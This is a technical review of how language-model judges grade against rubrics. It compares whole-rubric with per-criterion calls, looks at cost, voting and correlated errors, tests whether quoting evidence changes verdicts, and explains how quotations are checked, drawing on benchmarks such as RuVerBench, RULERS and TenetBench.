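| Cost of separate calls, relative to whole-rubric calls | 1.82 times | 1.79 times | 1.23 times |

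Testing three judges on nine panels gave 27 comparisons. Whole-rubric calls were more accurate in 13, separate calls in 11, and three were ties. Only two differences remained significant after Rao and Callison-Burch corrected for the number of comparisons. Both favoured the whole rubric on the learner essays, by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini.

The halo argument predicts the opposite. Part of the explanation is that these judges marked the essays too low, and were less harsh when they saw all the criteria together. Luna's average score rose from 1.28 levels below the human label to 1.05 below. Its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. The human scores may contain halo too. If the raters let their overall impression of an essay affect their score for every trait, a judge that does the same will match them more often, and the test will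 count this as accuracy.

The number of criteria in a call affected the verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch graded a sample twice with the same whole-rubric calls. Switching between whole-rubric and single-criterion calls changed verdicts more often than repeating the whole-rubric calls did, by 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points depending on the judge. Model updates during the eight-day gap could explain some of this difference. The rest looks like interference between criteria, but it didn't make the verdicts consistently better or worse.

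*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found that separate calls did more harm when the judge also had to explain its judgments. Across 12 judges, they lowered macro-F1, which weights rare and common labels equally, by 3.0 points when the judge wrote rationales and by 0.2 points when it did not. Perhaps a joint call lets the judge use what it has written about one criterion when it considers the next, which can provide useful information as well as spread a halo effect.

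A judge given one criterion at a time also can't detect when two criteria overlap, as the two HealthBench criteria about pressure during labour do. A judge given both can choose which one applies to a sentence of advice, while two separate calls might apply both.

### What separate calls cost

In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost came from the judges' output, including their private reasoning, and a judge has to write about every criterion either way. Some providers also discount requests that begin with the same text, because they can store the processed opening and reuse it. Without that discount, separate calls to Luna would have cost 2.36 times as much as whole-rubric calls.

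Those submissions were mostly short, and separate calls add many more tokens when submissions are long. With 15 criteria, a judge reads a 49,400-token transcript once in a joint call but 15 times in separate calls, for a total of about 741,000 tokens. The order of the prompt affects how many of those tokens are discounted. Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion before the submission, so the prompts stopped being identical before the submission began, and almost none of the separate Luna calls received a discount on the submission. Putting the submission first and the criterion last should let the provider reuse the transcript at the lower price.

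### Extra votes and extra judges

A developer could spend the same money asking one judge several times and taking the majority verdict. On RuVerBench, this improved accuracy on both reports and transcripts, especially transcripts, but most of the benefit came within three to five votes. Voting cancels out random variation between calls, but it won't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

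Sunkavalli's essay scores have the same limitation. Nine of the 12 judges met the study's standard for consistency with one score per essay, and the other three needed two. But on a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 below. Averaging more scores from the harshest judge would make its results more consistent but wouldn't correct its harshness.

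Adding different judges ought to do better, provided that they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, it is right 80% of the time, exactly as often as one judge alone. Between these extremes, averaging $n$ equally accurate judges whose errors have correlation $\rho$ reduces random error as much as averaging

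$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent judges, ten are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges share many errors, even when they work differently. They compared the three language model judges with Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. From each of the seven panels that mostly use graded scales, they took the 12 verdicts on which Jev was most confidently wrong. The language model judges gave 252 verdicts on those 84 pairs, and 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

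If all the judges are too harsh, they will often agree by coincidence, so the researchers estimated how much agreement to expect without shared errors. They based the estimate on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to other submissions with the same criterion and human label, which predicted 50.3% agreement. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the language model judges repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, against an expected 47.9%. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had several ratings. Giving the language model judges the whole rubric made no real difference; they still repeated 96.8% of Jev's answers.

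Combining the judges did little to improve accuracy. When Rao and Callison-Burch took the median verdict of several judges, it was never clearly more accurate than the best single judge. On the learner essays, the median of the three language model judges was 12.8 points worse than Gemini alone, because the other two were much less accurate and could outvote it. The researchers also simulated using Jev first and passing only its least confident verdicts to one of the three language model judges. This gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when they used the correct answers to choose the confidence cut-off. On seven of the nine panels, however, it matched the best language model judge for less than half the cost.

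In RuVerBench, the errors of the three leading judges overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on transcripts, but this is still more than chance would produce. If overlap means the cases both judges get wrong as a share of the cases either gets wrong, two judges with independent error rates of 8% would overlap by about 4%. RuVerBench also counts all errors, not just the most confident ones, and leaves out ambiguous criteria. A second judge from another company can therefore catch some mistakes, and is probably more useful on clear yes-or-no criteria than on qualities that people dispute.

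In RuVerBench, judges erred mainly by accepting partial evidence as meeting a whole criterion or by adding demands that the criterion didn't contain. On transcripts, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. These patterns didn't hold for every task, and GPT-5.4 was more lenient on reports.

Instructions can also change how strict a judge is, which can raise or lower its accuracy. When the researchers told judges to pass a transcript only if it satisfied the criterion explicitly and completely, balanced accuracy rose by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and fell by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6, which had been the stronger judge. A developer who changes the prompt and the number of criteria per call at the same time won't know which change affected the score.

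### When separate calls are worth their price

The case for separate calls, or at least for batches of two or three criteria, is strongest for long agent transcripts. The choice made a large difference to accuracy on RuVerBench, and placing the transcript first can limit the cost. For short answers, one call for the whole rubric is a reasonable default, especially if the judge has to write rationales. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, it cut the cost of using Luna and Gemini by about 45% with no consistent loss of accuracy. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence that a simple rubric-based grader did as well as or better than more complex methods in several fields.

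Separate calls may still be worthwhile on short work if someone will use the individual verdicts. A student told that her grammar is weak and her argument strong needs those scores to reflect two different things, and Sunkavalli's small test suggests that separate calls help. If only the total matters, as when ranking two models, some halo effect may do little harm.

Separate calls also make disputed verdicts easier to check. A reviewer can rerun the call about blinding alone, under the original conditions. If the developer rewrites the criterion about clarity, the other three verdicts on the patient summary remain valid. If one call judges all four criteria, changing one criterion changes the prompt behind every verdict, so the developer has to grade the whole summary again.

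The better method varied with the judge and the task, so it is worth trying both on a small set of human-labelled submissions before paying for either at scale. The trial should include an identical rerun, because Luna changed 13.8% of its verdicts when it repeated a call, and a developer who hasn't measured this variation could mistake it for an effect of separating the criteria.

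## Does having to quote evidence change the verdict?

In the experiments below, instructions about evidence change judges' verdicts, often by making the judges stricter. It is much less clear how much of the change comes from having to quote the passage behind the verdict.

### How a quotation could help

One argument is that quoting forces the judge to search. Without having to quote, a judge grading the patient summary could pass the criterion about blinding because the summary sounds candid overall. A judge that has to quote must find a sentence that meets the criterion, and if none does, it may revise that impression. This should matter most in long agent transcripts, where the relevant line may be one of thousands.

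Quoting also changes the judge's input when it decides, because that input includes its own earlier output. Once the judge has copied out "Both doctors and patients knew who got the drug", it has that sentence in its input immediately before it writes the verdict.

The third argument is that quoting discourages the judge from supplying what the submission left out. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of judges doing this. Its benchmark has 900 logic puzzles in which a model must prove a conclusion from a list of rules and facts. In one attempted proof, the model inferred "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the puzzle's Rule 5, under which the first two together imply the third. The conclusion doesn't follow without that rule, but language model judges accepted the step. Prover9, a program that checks formal proofs, rejected it.

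A judge that had to quote the step's use of Rule 5 would have found nothing to quote. But it could have copied Rule 5 from the puzzle, so judges need to be told to quote only from the submission. This is a single case, and Wu and colleagues did not test such a requirement.

They also describe the opposite mistake, which a quotation would be less likely to prevent. A proof cited three premises: A or B is true, A rules out infection, and B rules out infection. It concluded that there was no infection. The step is valid and all its premises are on the page, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as judge, marked it invalid. In a wider test, that judge agreed with human annotators on 77% of proof steps. When the same model only translated the steps into formal notation and Prover9 gave the verdict, agreement rose to 99%. The model evidently read the steps well enough, and its mistakes came mostly from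 deciding what followed from them.

Requiring quotations could also do harm, because a judge told to find support may quote a passage that only looks relevant, and a long submission nearly always contains one.

### Before the verdict or after it

A quotation written after the verdict can justify it but not change it, like any other rationale given afterward. The requirement to quote might still affect the verdict, because the judge reads the instruction before it answers and may be more careful when it has to produce a passage.

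A quotation placed before the verdict may still come too late to affect it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had judges write their reasoning before their verdict, then looked at the probabilities that one judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave to the possible verdicts. In 279 responses, the verdict it wrote always had a probability of at least 99.998%, so the reasoning had already determined the verdict. If other judges work the same way, a quotation needs to come before the reasoning to affect the verdict.

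### RULERS

Hong and colleagues built a grading method, RULERS, that combines quotations with two other measures, and they tested what happens without each one.

First, a language model converts the rubric into a fixed checklist that states the type of evidence each item needs. The checklist had 20 items in each of the four test tasks. A program stores the checklist with a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone edited the text. Every submission is graded against the same version. Hong and colleagues call this locking the rubric.

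The judge then rates each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and supplies evidence. A program combines the ratings $d_j$ for the items $C_k$ that belong to one trait, such as organisation:

$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_{j \in C_k} d_j}{2|C_k|}$$

It converts the result to the trait's scale. Five items rated 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 6/10, which is 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

Finally, the program calibrates these results to human marks by fitting a regression to 200 texts that people have marked, then adjusting the predictions to match the distribution of the human marks. If people gave the top mark to 5% of the 200 texts, the highest 5% of predictions get the top mark too.

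In one example, a student urges readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a programme that took aid overseas after the Second World War. The judge gave a 2 for stating a clear position, quoting "I think that you should defineatly join the Saegoing Cowboys", and a 1 for grammar and spelling, quoting "oppurtunity of a lifetime". The four trait scores were 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the calibrated score was 4, the same as the human mark.

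With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RULERS reached a QWK of 0.708 on a large set of student essays, compared with 0.458 when the judge gave one overall mark. Calibrating the overall marks raised their QWK to 0.541, so calibration explains part of the gap. The rest isn't necessarily due to better verdicts, because in the worked example the calibration for RULERS also used the essay's length and the judge's confidence, while the rival methods' calibration used only their final scores. If people tend to give longer essays higher marks, length alone could account for some of the remaining difference.

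One of those rivals, a 2024 method by Lee and colleagues, scores each trait of an essay separately. Hong and colleagues list it as requiring no quotations, but they were describing a competing method, so their summary doesn't settle whether it was an early case of quoting before scoring.

The more direct evidence comes from removing one part of RULERS at a time. Each figure below is a QWK with its standard error, again for GPT-4o-mini:

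| Version | Student essays | Summaries | English learners' essays | Text written from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RULERS | 0.708 ± 0.006 | 0.398 ± 0.031 | 0.529 ± 0.020 | 0.614 ± 0.029 |
| Without evidence | 0.683 ± 0.041 | 0.374 ± 0.026 | 0.509 ± 0.022 | 0.561 ± 0.032 |
| Without the locked rubric | 0.677 ± 0.045 | 0.341 ± 0.031 | 0.506 ± 0.023 | 0.548 ± 0.041 |
| Without matching the spread of human marks | 0.657 ± 0.060 | 0.340 ± 0.021 | 0.491 ± 0.023 | 0.504 ± 0.019 |

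Removing the evidence lowered agreement on all four tasks, but by less than removing either of the other parts did. The drops are also small relative to the uncertainty. If the two versions are treated as independent, the drop on student essays is about 0.6 standard errors, and the largest drop, on text written from data, is about 1.2. Both versions graded the same kinds of text, so a paired comparison might be more precise, but Hong and colleagues don't give one. If the evidence made no difference, agreement would still fall on all four tasks by chance one time in 16. The standard error on student essays is seven times larger without evidence than with it, and the paper doesn't explain why.

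Even if the falls are real, they don't show that quoting improved the judge's verdicts. This version removed both the quotations and the program that checks them. The prompt also tells the judge to lower its confidence when evidence is weak. The calibration can use that confidence, so the evidence could improve the final score without changing any of the 20 ratings.

The order of the steps is also a problem. The published prompt has the judge outline each paragraph, rate all 20 items, and only then supply quotations. In the sample output, each rating comes before its evidence. If the full prompt has the same order, the experiment provides little evidence about how quoting before deciding affects the verdict.

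### Listing the evidence, then ruling against it

In Xu's fact-checking study, the judge reads a claim with some evidence and chooses one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. The main test included 150 claims that a public dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by people with lung disease. A panel of three judges returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

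Xu calls this mistake cherry-pick override. The judge picks a side even though the evidence points both ways and the judge may say so. Four newer judges made this mistake on 21% to 48% of the claims with conflicting evidence.

Xu then asked each judge, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence contained material support for the claim and material evidence against it, and required a quoted passage for each side. Two judges passed the validity tests that Xu had set in advance for this question, and both could often quote passages that contradicted their own verdicts. GPT-5.6 Terra found evidence on both sides for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had earlier picked one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. When the evidence did point one way and the judge had said so, Terra reported both sides only 8% of the time and Sonnet 12%.

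That question came after the verdict, so it could not have changed the verdict. In another test, the judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim. In a second call, it was given the list, the claim and the original evidence, and asked for a verdict.

| Judge | Picked a side on conflicting claims, without a list | With a list | Change in "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|---|
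| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 18.0% | +11.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% | 22.1% | +3.1 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% | 38.9% | none |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% | 25.0% | −5.0 points |

Listing the evidence helped three of the four judges, but new mistakes offset much of GPT-5.6 Terra's improvement. Terra picked a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims but wrongly reported a conflict on 11 more one-sided ones. Asking for evidence on both sides seems to have made it more likely to find some. The judge gpt-oss-120b improved without making more mistakes of this kind.

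Judges sometimes picked a side even after listing evidence against it. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them its list included evidence against that side. The same was true for 23 of the 33 conflicting claims on which Claude Sonnet 5 picked a side. Typically, the judge had listed two opposing items.

A quotation requirement might have a similar effect, but Xu's judges listed evidence in their own words. They also got an extra call, and the experiment did not test using that call for something else. The labels are uncertain too, so some of the supposed mistakes may be defensible. Two reviewers each looked at 20 claims to decide which had a conflict that a verdict should preserve, and they chose none in common.

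Other changes affected the results as much as listing the evidence did, or more. The standard prompt defined "conflicting", told judges not to reduce mixed evidence to one side, and gave three examples. With a prompt that defined each of the four labels in just a clause, judges picked a side on 59% to 64% of conflicting claims. Defining the verdict carefully therefore made a bigger difference than listing the evidence. Switching gpt-oss-120b to a different hosting service, with the same prompt and claims, changed 22% of its verdicts. Its rate of picking a side fell from 48.3% to 38.8%, about as much as when it listed the evidence first. Xu did not repeat runs under the same conditions, so the confidence intervals do not include this kind of variation.

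### Telling judges to check quotations

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested language model judges on legal citations. A judge saw a paragraph from a court opinion or a lawyer's brief, along with the page it cited, and had to say whether the page supported the paragraph's claim. Verma created errors by changing the page number within the same case, so the new page was usually on a related subject but didn't support the claim.

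On court opinions, 14 model configurations caught between 37% and 61% of the wrong pages. Verma examined the ones GPT-5 missed and found that in about two-thirds of them, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it does not. For example, one paragraph quoted a court as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context". The page supplied was about competition among Atlantic City casinos, but GPT-5 accepted it and cited similar wording that wasn't there. Where the paragraph contained a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page in 92% of the errors GPT-5 failed to catch, so searching the page for those words would have exposed most of these errors.

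Verma then changed the prompt. It told the judge to check that quoted words appeared on the page, to decide whether that particular page supported the claim, and not to say that the page "expressly states" something unless it does. It also added an example of a page on the right topic that didn't support the claim. These are some of the results on court opinions:

| Judge | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations rejected |
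|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% → 66.2% | 11.2% → 22.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% → 68.8% | 11.6% → 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% → 67.7% | 11.0% → 13.7% |

The new prompt reduced false passes but increased false fails. Every configuration caught more wrong pages, by 10 to 28 points on court opinions and 7 to 36 points on briefs, but also rejected more valid citations, by 1 to 25 points across the two sets.

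Verma's conclusion that the prompt made judges more sceptical overall, rather than more selective, seems a little harsh. In 13 of the 14 configurations on court opinions and 11 of the 14 on briefs, the share of wrong pages caught rose by more than the share of valid citations rejected. If catching wrong pages and accepting valid citations mattered equally, most judges would have improved.

In practice, valid citations greatly outnumber wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer uses GPT-5 to check 1,000 citations, 20 of which give the wrong page. At the rates above, the new prompt would catch about 14 of the 20 instead of 11, but it would wrongly reject about 166 valid citations instead of 114. The reviewer would have to look at about 50 extra citations to find three more errors.

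The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of quoting either. The judge only had to check any quotations already in the paragraph. Several instructions also changed at once, and the new example could have had its own effect. For GPT-5, the gain was 14.1 points when the paragraph contained a quotation and 10.5 when it did not, so most of the improvement can't have come from matching quoted words.

The examples in the prompt also put the verdict before the rationale. GPT-4.1, which does no private reasoning before it answers, still had the largest gain on both sets. An instruction about evidence can apparently change a verdict before the judge has written any evidence. If scores fall after a developer adds a quotation requirement, the cause may therefore be the stricter prompt.

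### An experiment that would isolate the quotation

Researchers could measure the effect of quoting alone by giving the same judge the same submissions and criteria in five versions of the task and comparing its verdicts with human verdicts.

| Version | What the judge writes, in order |
|---|---|
| A | verdict |
| B | rationale in its own words, then verdict |
| C | relevant quotation, then verdict |
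| D | verdict, then relevant quotation |
| E | a sentence copied from a fixed place in the submission, then verdict |

Comparing C with D would show whether the order matters. Comparing D with A would show whether judges decide differently when they know they will have to quote. If C did better than B, quoting would have some advantage over ordinary written reasoning. If C also did better than E, the benefit would come from finding the right passage, not just from writing more before deciding.

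Everything else in the prompt would have to stay the same, including how strict it tells the judge to be. A judge that finds no passage should write "none" and still be free to pass the submission on that criterion, since otherwise the experiment would also test a default-fail rule. The researchers should turn off private reasoning or test it separately, because a judge that reasons privately may search the submission for evidence in every version of the prompt. They should also leave out calibration and any program that changes a verdict when a quotation fails a check.

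The experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose quoting corrects 6% of the judge's verdicts and makes another 4% wrong, for a net gain of 2 points in accuracy. Researchers would need about 2,000 verdicts in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if the judge's verdicts varied a lot from call to call. RuVerBench, with 2,458 human-labelled cases, is about the right size.

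Hong and colleagues, Xu, and Verma did not directly test whether having to quote evidence changes the verdict. Xu's experiment comes closest, because the judge wrote out the evidence in one call and gave its verdict in the next. To test quoting, Xu would need to require exact quotations and add a version in which the judge does something else in the first call.

The results should also be broken down by type of criterion, because opposite effects could cancel out in an average. Quoting first might help a judge decide whether the patient summary mentions blinding, but make it worse at deciding whether the summary is clear, by drawing its attention to one clear sentence.

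## How is a quotation checked, and what does a match prove?

Judges sometimes misquote a submission: they tidy up a sentence while copying it, run two sentences together, or invent one. A program can check a quotation by searching for the quoted words in the submission. This takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time, but the result depends heavily on what the program accepts as a match.

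### The steps of a check

Suppose the patient summary contains some markdown, the plain-text symbols that produce bold type, headings and lists. The stored version of its last sentence is

`Both **doctors** and **patients** knew who got the drug.`

The judge passes criterion (2), which requires the summary to say that the trial was not blinded, and quotes "Both doctors and patients knew who got the drug". A simple search for those words fails because the stored text has asterisks in the middle of them. A more careful program takes these steps:

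1. It searches only the submission, so that a sentence copied from the task or the rubric doesn't count.
2. It strips the formatting from both the submission and the quotation, which removes the asterisks.
3. It normalises both texts so that double spaces, curly quotation marks and different kinds of dash no longer matter. It may also ignore capital letters.
4. It searches for the quotation as an exact string. Here it finds one match.
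5. If it finds none, it tries a tolerant match, which allows for an ellipsis or a small copying error.
6. It records the position and the type of match. Here the words are characters 75 to 121 of the plain text, in sentence 3, and they match exactly once the formatting is gone.
7. If the tolerant match fails too, the program asks the judge again, records an abstention or fails the verdict, depending on what the developer has chosen.

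Cleaning up the text can create false matches. If the writer had crossed out "The trial was blinded", a program that removes strikethrough marks but keeps the words would still match a quotation of that sentence. A very short quotation can match more than one passage. The word "patients" occurs twice in the summary, so a judge that quotes only that word hasn't identified a specific passage.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the full matching rules from its test of how well models quote clinical guidelines. Normalising made a large difference for some models. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations, 44.8% matched character for character and another 23.9% matched only after normalisation. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 99.5% and 0.5%.

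Their tolerant rule accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if the fragments around it occur in the source in the same order. The program ignores fragments shorter than ten characters and requires at least two longer ones. This allows for ordinary abridgement, but the rule would also accept "The drug was safe ... in children" as a quotation from "The drug was safe in adults, but nobody has tested it in children". Limiting how much text an ellipsis can skip would reduce this risk.

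A similarity measure that only counts shared words can miss a change in meaning. It would score "The drug cut hospital stays from 7 to 9 days" as a perfect match because the sentence has exactly the same words as the real one, in a different order. A check that tolerates small differences should still reject any change to a number or to a word like "not".

When a quotation has no match, asking the judge again is an easy way to fix a copying error. The judge should be free to change its verdict as well as the quotation. Otherwise, it will tend to look for any passage that fits the verdict it has already given. Another option is to record an abstention, which sends the case to a person. Recording a fail is the harshest option, and it may penalize the submission for the judge's mistake.

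### How often quotations match

In *TenetBench*, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) ran a quotation check on 1,343 verdicts. Their benchmark tests whether language models help professionals break their codes of ethics. It has 3,433 requests in Russian, each of which would lead a notary, doctor or other professional to breach a particular clause. Each request is paired with a harmless one set in the same situation.

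Fourteen combinations of model and reasoning setting each answered 279 of the breaching requests and 396 harmless ones. A judge built on Qwen3.6-27B received the clause, the situation, the request and the answer, and decided whether the answer conflicted with the clause. When it found a violation, it had to quote the offending words where possible and explain the conflict.

The judge found violations in 67% of the answers to breaching requests. Eleven of the 14 combinations violated the clause more than 60% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 violated it least often, at 15%. The models with the fewest violations mostly avoided them by refusing the request, and no model refused more than 3% of the harmless twins.

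The quotation check covered violations of clauses that prohibit something:

| Result of the search | Quotations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 837 | 62.3% |
| In the answer, but the judge had left out the markdown | 288 | 21.4% |
| Shortened or reordered | 133 | 9.9% |
| Not in the answer | 85 | 6.3% |

Anichkov and colleagues set a target in advance of a 95% exact-match rate for the judge's quotations, and the judge missed it by a wide margin. The rate rose to 93.7% when they ignored formatting and counted partial matches. On the part of the data they released, the rate was 62.7% for exact matches and 95.1% under the looser count.

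A program that threw out every verdict without an exact match would have discarded 506 verdicts. In 288 of these, the judge had copied the right words but the search missed them. Another 133 had shortened or reordered quotations, which someone would have to read because reordering may be harmless or may reverse a sentence's meaning. Only 85 had quotations that were not in the answer at all.

Those 85 verdicts may still be right, since a judge can notice a real violation and then misquote the sentence that shows it. On 1,200 answers to breaching requests, the judge and a panel of specialists agreed closely on whether the answer violated the clause. Cohen's kappa was 0.839, and Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that is steadier when one label is much more common than the others, was 0.915.

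### Four claims behind one quotation

A match shows that the quoted words appear in the source. Readers may take a quotation to show three other things, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | How it could fail for a patient summary | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The words are in the submission | The judge quotes "Neither doctors nor patients knew", which the summary does not contain | A program searches for the words |
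| The words keep their meaning in context | The judge quotes "nobody knew who got the drug" from a summary that says "It is untrue that nobody knew who got the drug" | Someone reads the surrounding text |
| The words support the verdict | The judge quotes "The trial had 120 patients" as evidence about blinding | Someone compares the quotation with the criterion |
| The verdict followed the criterion | The judge passes the summary because it seems candid, then looks for a sentence to quote | Researchers change the criterion and see whether the verdict changes |

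A genuine quotation can still mislead, for example when it is a warning. In TenetBench, 551 answers to breaching requests contained a warning but no refusal, and 400 of them still violated the clause. A judge could have accurately quoted the warning as evidence that the answer was acceptable. TenetBench guards against this by instructing the judge that a warning never excuses a violation.

Checking a quotation's words is also easier than checking their meaning or source. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and had AI agents look for them using a database of court opinions. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of quotations with a word or two changed and 83.2% of misrepresentations of a case's content. It caught only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, at least partly because free copies of court opinions often lack the official page numbers.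 GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error.

The recorded position of a quotation stops being useful once someone edits or reformats the submission, unless the grading program has saved the exact text that the judge read.

### Genuine quotations that prove too little

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a genuine quotation supports the whole claim it is attached to. They asked 14 models 222 medical questions and gave them relevant sections from four American clinical guidelines. The models had to answer in two or three sentences and attach a short, exact quotation to each claim. A program checked the quotations, and a language model judged whether they supported the claims.

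These models were writing answers, not grading them, but a judge's rationale similarly makes a claim about the submission that its quotation is supposed to support.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their genuine quotations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
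| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

All of Opus 5's quotations passed the check, so a developer judging by that result alone would have rated it equal to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5's quotations were also nearly always relevant. Of its 645 claims with a genuine quotation, the judge rated 244 fully supported, 399 partly supported and 2 unsupported.

Usually the claim contained a detail that the quotation lacked. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start. Less often, a claim overstated the strength of a guideline's recommendation, extended it to more patients, or presented a correlation as a cause.

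Opus 5 scored low partly because it wrote long sentences, and longer claims contain more details to support. But it also trailed GPT-5.4 on claims of under 25 words, by 59.3% to 81.0%. Its score also depended on the judge, with the main judge finding full support for 37.8% of its quoted claims and Grok 4.3 for 29.6%. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the main judge's verdicts, and the main judge's agreement with them, measured by kappa, was 0.86 and 0.81.

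A judge grading the patient summary could make the same kind of mistake. It could quote "The drug cut hospital stays from 9 to 7 days" to support its verdict that the summary gives its main result with a number, then use its rationale to also praise the summary for explaining how certain that result is. The quotation supports the verdict but not the added praise.

### Changing the criterion to test the verdict

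A judge might decide from a general impression that an answer is improper, then quote a passage that happens to fit the criterion. Nobody could detect this from the quotation alone. Anichkov and colleagues tested for it by swapping the clause.

In one test, the judge re-evaluated 300 answers it had found in violation, but with the clause in the prompt replaced by one from another profession's code. The new clause should almost never apply, so a judge that follows the clause should now report no violation. A judge that reacts only to the answer would repeat its original verdict.

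When the researchers replaced the original clause with one from another profession, 91.3% of the verdicts changed to no violation (95% interval 87.6% to 94.0%). When they used a different clause from the same code, 68.7% changed to no violation. As a control, they reran the judge with the original clause, and it repeated 298 of the 300 verdicts.

The lower figure for the same code doesn't necessarily mean the judge was careless. In a hand check of 30 of those pairs, 9 of the replacement clauses still applied to the answer, compared with none of 30 from other professions. If about 30% of the replacements still applied, a careful judge would have changed roughly 70% of its verdicts.

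The 8.7% of verdicts that survived another profession's clause look more like real failures. The researchers read 22 of these verdicts and found none in which the new clause clearly applied, though they could not decide on six.

The judge may also have relied on two notes in its prompt that described how the request was designed to threaten the clause, although it was instructed not to base its verdict on them. Removing the notes barely changed the results of the swap between professions. But in a separate test on 700 answers, removing them moved a net 6% of verdicts towards no violation, three times the limit set in advance. The judge's rationales also reused words from the notes at a higher rate than words from the clause.

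The swap test shows that violation verdicts usually disappear when the clause no longer applies. It does not show that the judge would find a violation when a relevant clause replaces an irrelevant one. A verdict can also depend on the criterion and still be wrong, so the comparison with specialists' labels is also necessary.

Developers can run a small version of this test on their own rubrics. For the patient summary, they could replace "says the trial was not blinded" with "names the hospital where the trial took place". If the judge still passes the criterion, its verdict probably doesn't depend on what the criterion says.

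### Criteria that no single quotation can settle

For some verdicts, the judge has no passage to quote. Before building their benchmark, Anichkov and colleagues had a reader go through 745 clauses from professional codes and decide whether a piece of text could violate each one. The reader decided that text could violate only 155 of them, about one in five. Another 34% contained no rule, and 14.5% were too vague to state a definite requirement. The remaining clauses presumably concern what professionals do, which may not show in an answer. A second reader labelled 162 of the clauses without seeing the first reader's labels and agreed on 87.7%.

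People who write rubrics choose criteria with grading in mind, so more of their criteria should be possible to check with a quotation. But even a well-written rubric may ask about things that one passage can't prove.

**Absence.** No quotation can prove that the patient summary doesn't recommend a change of dose (criterion 3). The judge can instead supply a record of what it looked for, which parts of the text it covered and the closest thing it found. For the patient summary, it could list the topic of each sentence (the result, the size of the trial, who knew the treatment) and note that none of them concerns dosage. A program can confirm that the list covers every sentence and search for words such as "dose" and "mg". The judge's reading is still necessary because that search would miss "take two tablets instead of one".

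The record should also show whether the judge had the complete text. TenetBench instructed its judge to answer "unclear" if an answer broke off early and the verdict depended on something being absent, but the judge did not follow that rule. Of its 9,450 verdicts, 126 concerned answers that had been cut short, and in 123 of those the judge asserted that something was absent. A program could catch such cases by checking whether the model that wrote the answer had reached its output limit.

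A failed search proves little if the collection is incomplete. Liu and colleagues' free database was missing 132 correct citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as fabricated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 did better partly because it confirmed 40 of them by looking elsewhere. A failed search also proves little when a judge sees only part of an agent's transcript.

For a criterion such as "mentions at least three side effects", the judge can quote three passages, and a program can check that they are in three different places. A person or a judge still has to confirm that they name three different side effects. "Mentions no more than three" also requires a search record to show that there isn't a fourth. A program can check some counts without a judge. For example, it can count the words in the patient summary's sentences (10, 5 and 9) and confirm that none has more than 25.

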